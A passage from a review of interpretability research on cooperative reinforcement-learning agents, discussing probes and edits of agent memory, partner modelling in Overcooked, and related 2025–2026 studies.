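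A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that an agent doesn't use a representation, just as a successful probe is weak evidence that it does. If a probe could read an agent's destination from one of Kamthan's networks but no edit made the agent change destination, he could claim only that the network contains information about where the agent will go. To claim that an internal goal directs the agent there, he would need an edit like the one that moved the maze network's target.

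### Remembering a partner's ability

Coordination in sense (c), having a model of what teammates will do, requires information about them. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, tested whether agents acquire this information without special training. Their agents played Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a shared kitchen. The learning agent had a memory of 128 numbers and was trained with PPO.

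The agent's partners were fixed policies that differed in how quickly they could prepare ingredients and serve soup. A partner might act on every step when preparing ingredients but only once every nine steps when serving. The agent couldn't observe these speeds directly, but it had an extra action that assigned its partner to one of the two jobs. It could therefore make more soup by finding out which job its partner did faster.

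After training, agents with this control performed well with partners whose combinations of speeds they had never met. They also tended to give each partner the job it did faster. When the researchers replaced a partner halfway through an episode with one with the opposite strengths, soup production recovered and the agent gave the new partner a different job.

Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, these probes were no more accurate than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience with its partner. Accuracy rose most for agents that had trained with varied partners and could choose their jobs, and least for those that had trained with varied partners but couldn't choose.

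The "only" in the paper's title is a little too strong, because the agents without control still encoded some information about their partners, though less than the agents with control did. The probes are also harder to interpret because agents trained with just one partner encoded more than the agents without control, although they had never needed to tell partners apart. Some of the information may reflect events in the kitchen, since a fast cook changes what the agent observes. The agents with control also chose their partner's job to suit its speeds, so a probe might be predicting the speeds from the choice of job. A probe trained on the agent's past observations and actions would have been a better baseline than one trained on random numbers.

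The researchers didn't edit the agents' memory, so the study doesn't establish that the encoded speeds cause the choice of job. They suggest transferring one agent's memory to another episode as future work, which could become a direct test. If the encoded speeds do cause the choice, an agent working with a slow server but given the memory from an episode with a fast one should assign its partner to serving until experience corrects the mistake.

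In another experiment, the learning agents observed only their own location, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners ranged from competent to almost completely random. With new partners, agents with memory made 9.43 soups per episode if they had trained with varied partners and 5.8 if they had trained with a single partner. Agents without memory made 1.08.

Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents also developed internal models of their partners, but they report no probe results for these agents. The production figures show that varied training and memory helped, but an agent could achieve this improvement with a rule such as "if no soup is ready after a while, fetch the ingredients yourself", which responds to a poor partner without representing its ability.

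The study nevertheless suggests that agents are more likely to model a partner when they need its help. An agent that worked faster than those in the main experiments needed its partner less, and it learned a policy that didn't depend on the partner's abilities. Kamthan's agents had even less reason to learn about individual differences. Each trained with the same two partners throughout, all three could move equally well, and none had a memory in which to build up an estimate of a partner's ability.

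### How far this work has reached agents trained together

The maze, Sokoban and grid agents acted alone, and Mon-Williams's partners had finished learning before the main agent began. Agents that learn together are harder to study because a representation in one agent may make sense only in combination with another agent's habits. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe interpretability in this field as "anecdotal". They propose using probes to follow what agents learn during training, and steering agents' internal activity to distribute goals among them. They report no results for these proposals and warn that the methods can produce convincing but misleading explanations.

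Perhaps the closest experiment is by Jiang and colleagues, who disrupted units associated with waiting and proceeding and found that cooperation suffered. Weizhe Hong, who led the earlier comparison of mice and AI systems by Zhang and colleagues, claims in UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior* that the mechanisms behind social interaction are "remarkably similar" in both. Similar patterns of activity are weaker evidence than similar mechanisms would be, because different mechanisms can produce similar patterns.

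*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) describes trained policies as logical rules and compares the rules of different agents, including a pair that worked together in a simulated warehouse. The differences between that pair's rules kept changing after their rewards had levelled off. Kamthan's training curve levels off at about 500 episodes, but his agents might also have kept changing how they divided up the landmarks, so a probe trained on the networks at episode 500 might not work at episode 1,500.

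*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) labels internal features of language-model agents that exchange diplomatic messages. One feature responds to words like "our" and "your" when an agent is building an alliance. Such a label suggests what to investigate, but researchers would have to change the feature to find out whether it affects negotiations.

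*Not Just RLHF* (2026) shows that other agents' opinions can alter what a probe reads. The researchers trained probes to identify a model's answer to four-option questions, then showed the model wrong answers attributed to its peers. When a group of named peers strongly supported a wrong answer, the model adopted it 75.75% of the time, and the accuracy of the final layer's probe fell to 18.8%. This is below the 25% expected from guessing, so the pressure seems to have pushed the model's internal activity towards the wrong answer instead of just making it harder to read. However, the peers were only text in a prompt, so the model hadn't learned alongside them and they didn't adapt to it.

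Designers can also build in a partner model from the start. In *TOM2VEC*, Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to produce ten vectors that match its partner's internal activity while the partner reasons. The model then uses these vectors when choosing its own action. Across three Overcooked kitchens, this raised its average score from 94.7 to 106.7. A model that received its partner's actual next action and intention scored 117.7, while one trained to describe its partner's reasoning in words scored 97.6. The vectors also helped the model answer questions about its partner's beliefs and next actions.

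This is encouraging for anyone who wants agents to predict one another, especially since language models did worse at household tasks when Szlatincsán and colleagues told them to name their partner's next action. But Sivakumaran and colleagues trained the model to match its partner's reasoning and didn't reward it for its game score, so their results can't show that agents rewarded only for covering landmarks would learn to predict their teammates.

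None of these studies reads a teammate's future choice from the networks of agents that learned together by reinforcement learning, then alters that information to see whether the agents divide the work differently. Trying this on the landmark task would take little computation, because each of Kamthan's networks has about a thousandth as many adjustable numbers as the maze network. A researcher could test each of its 128 hidden units individually.
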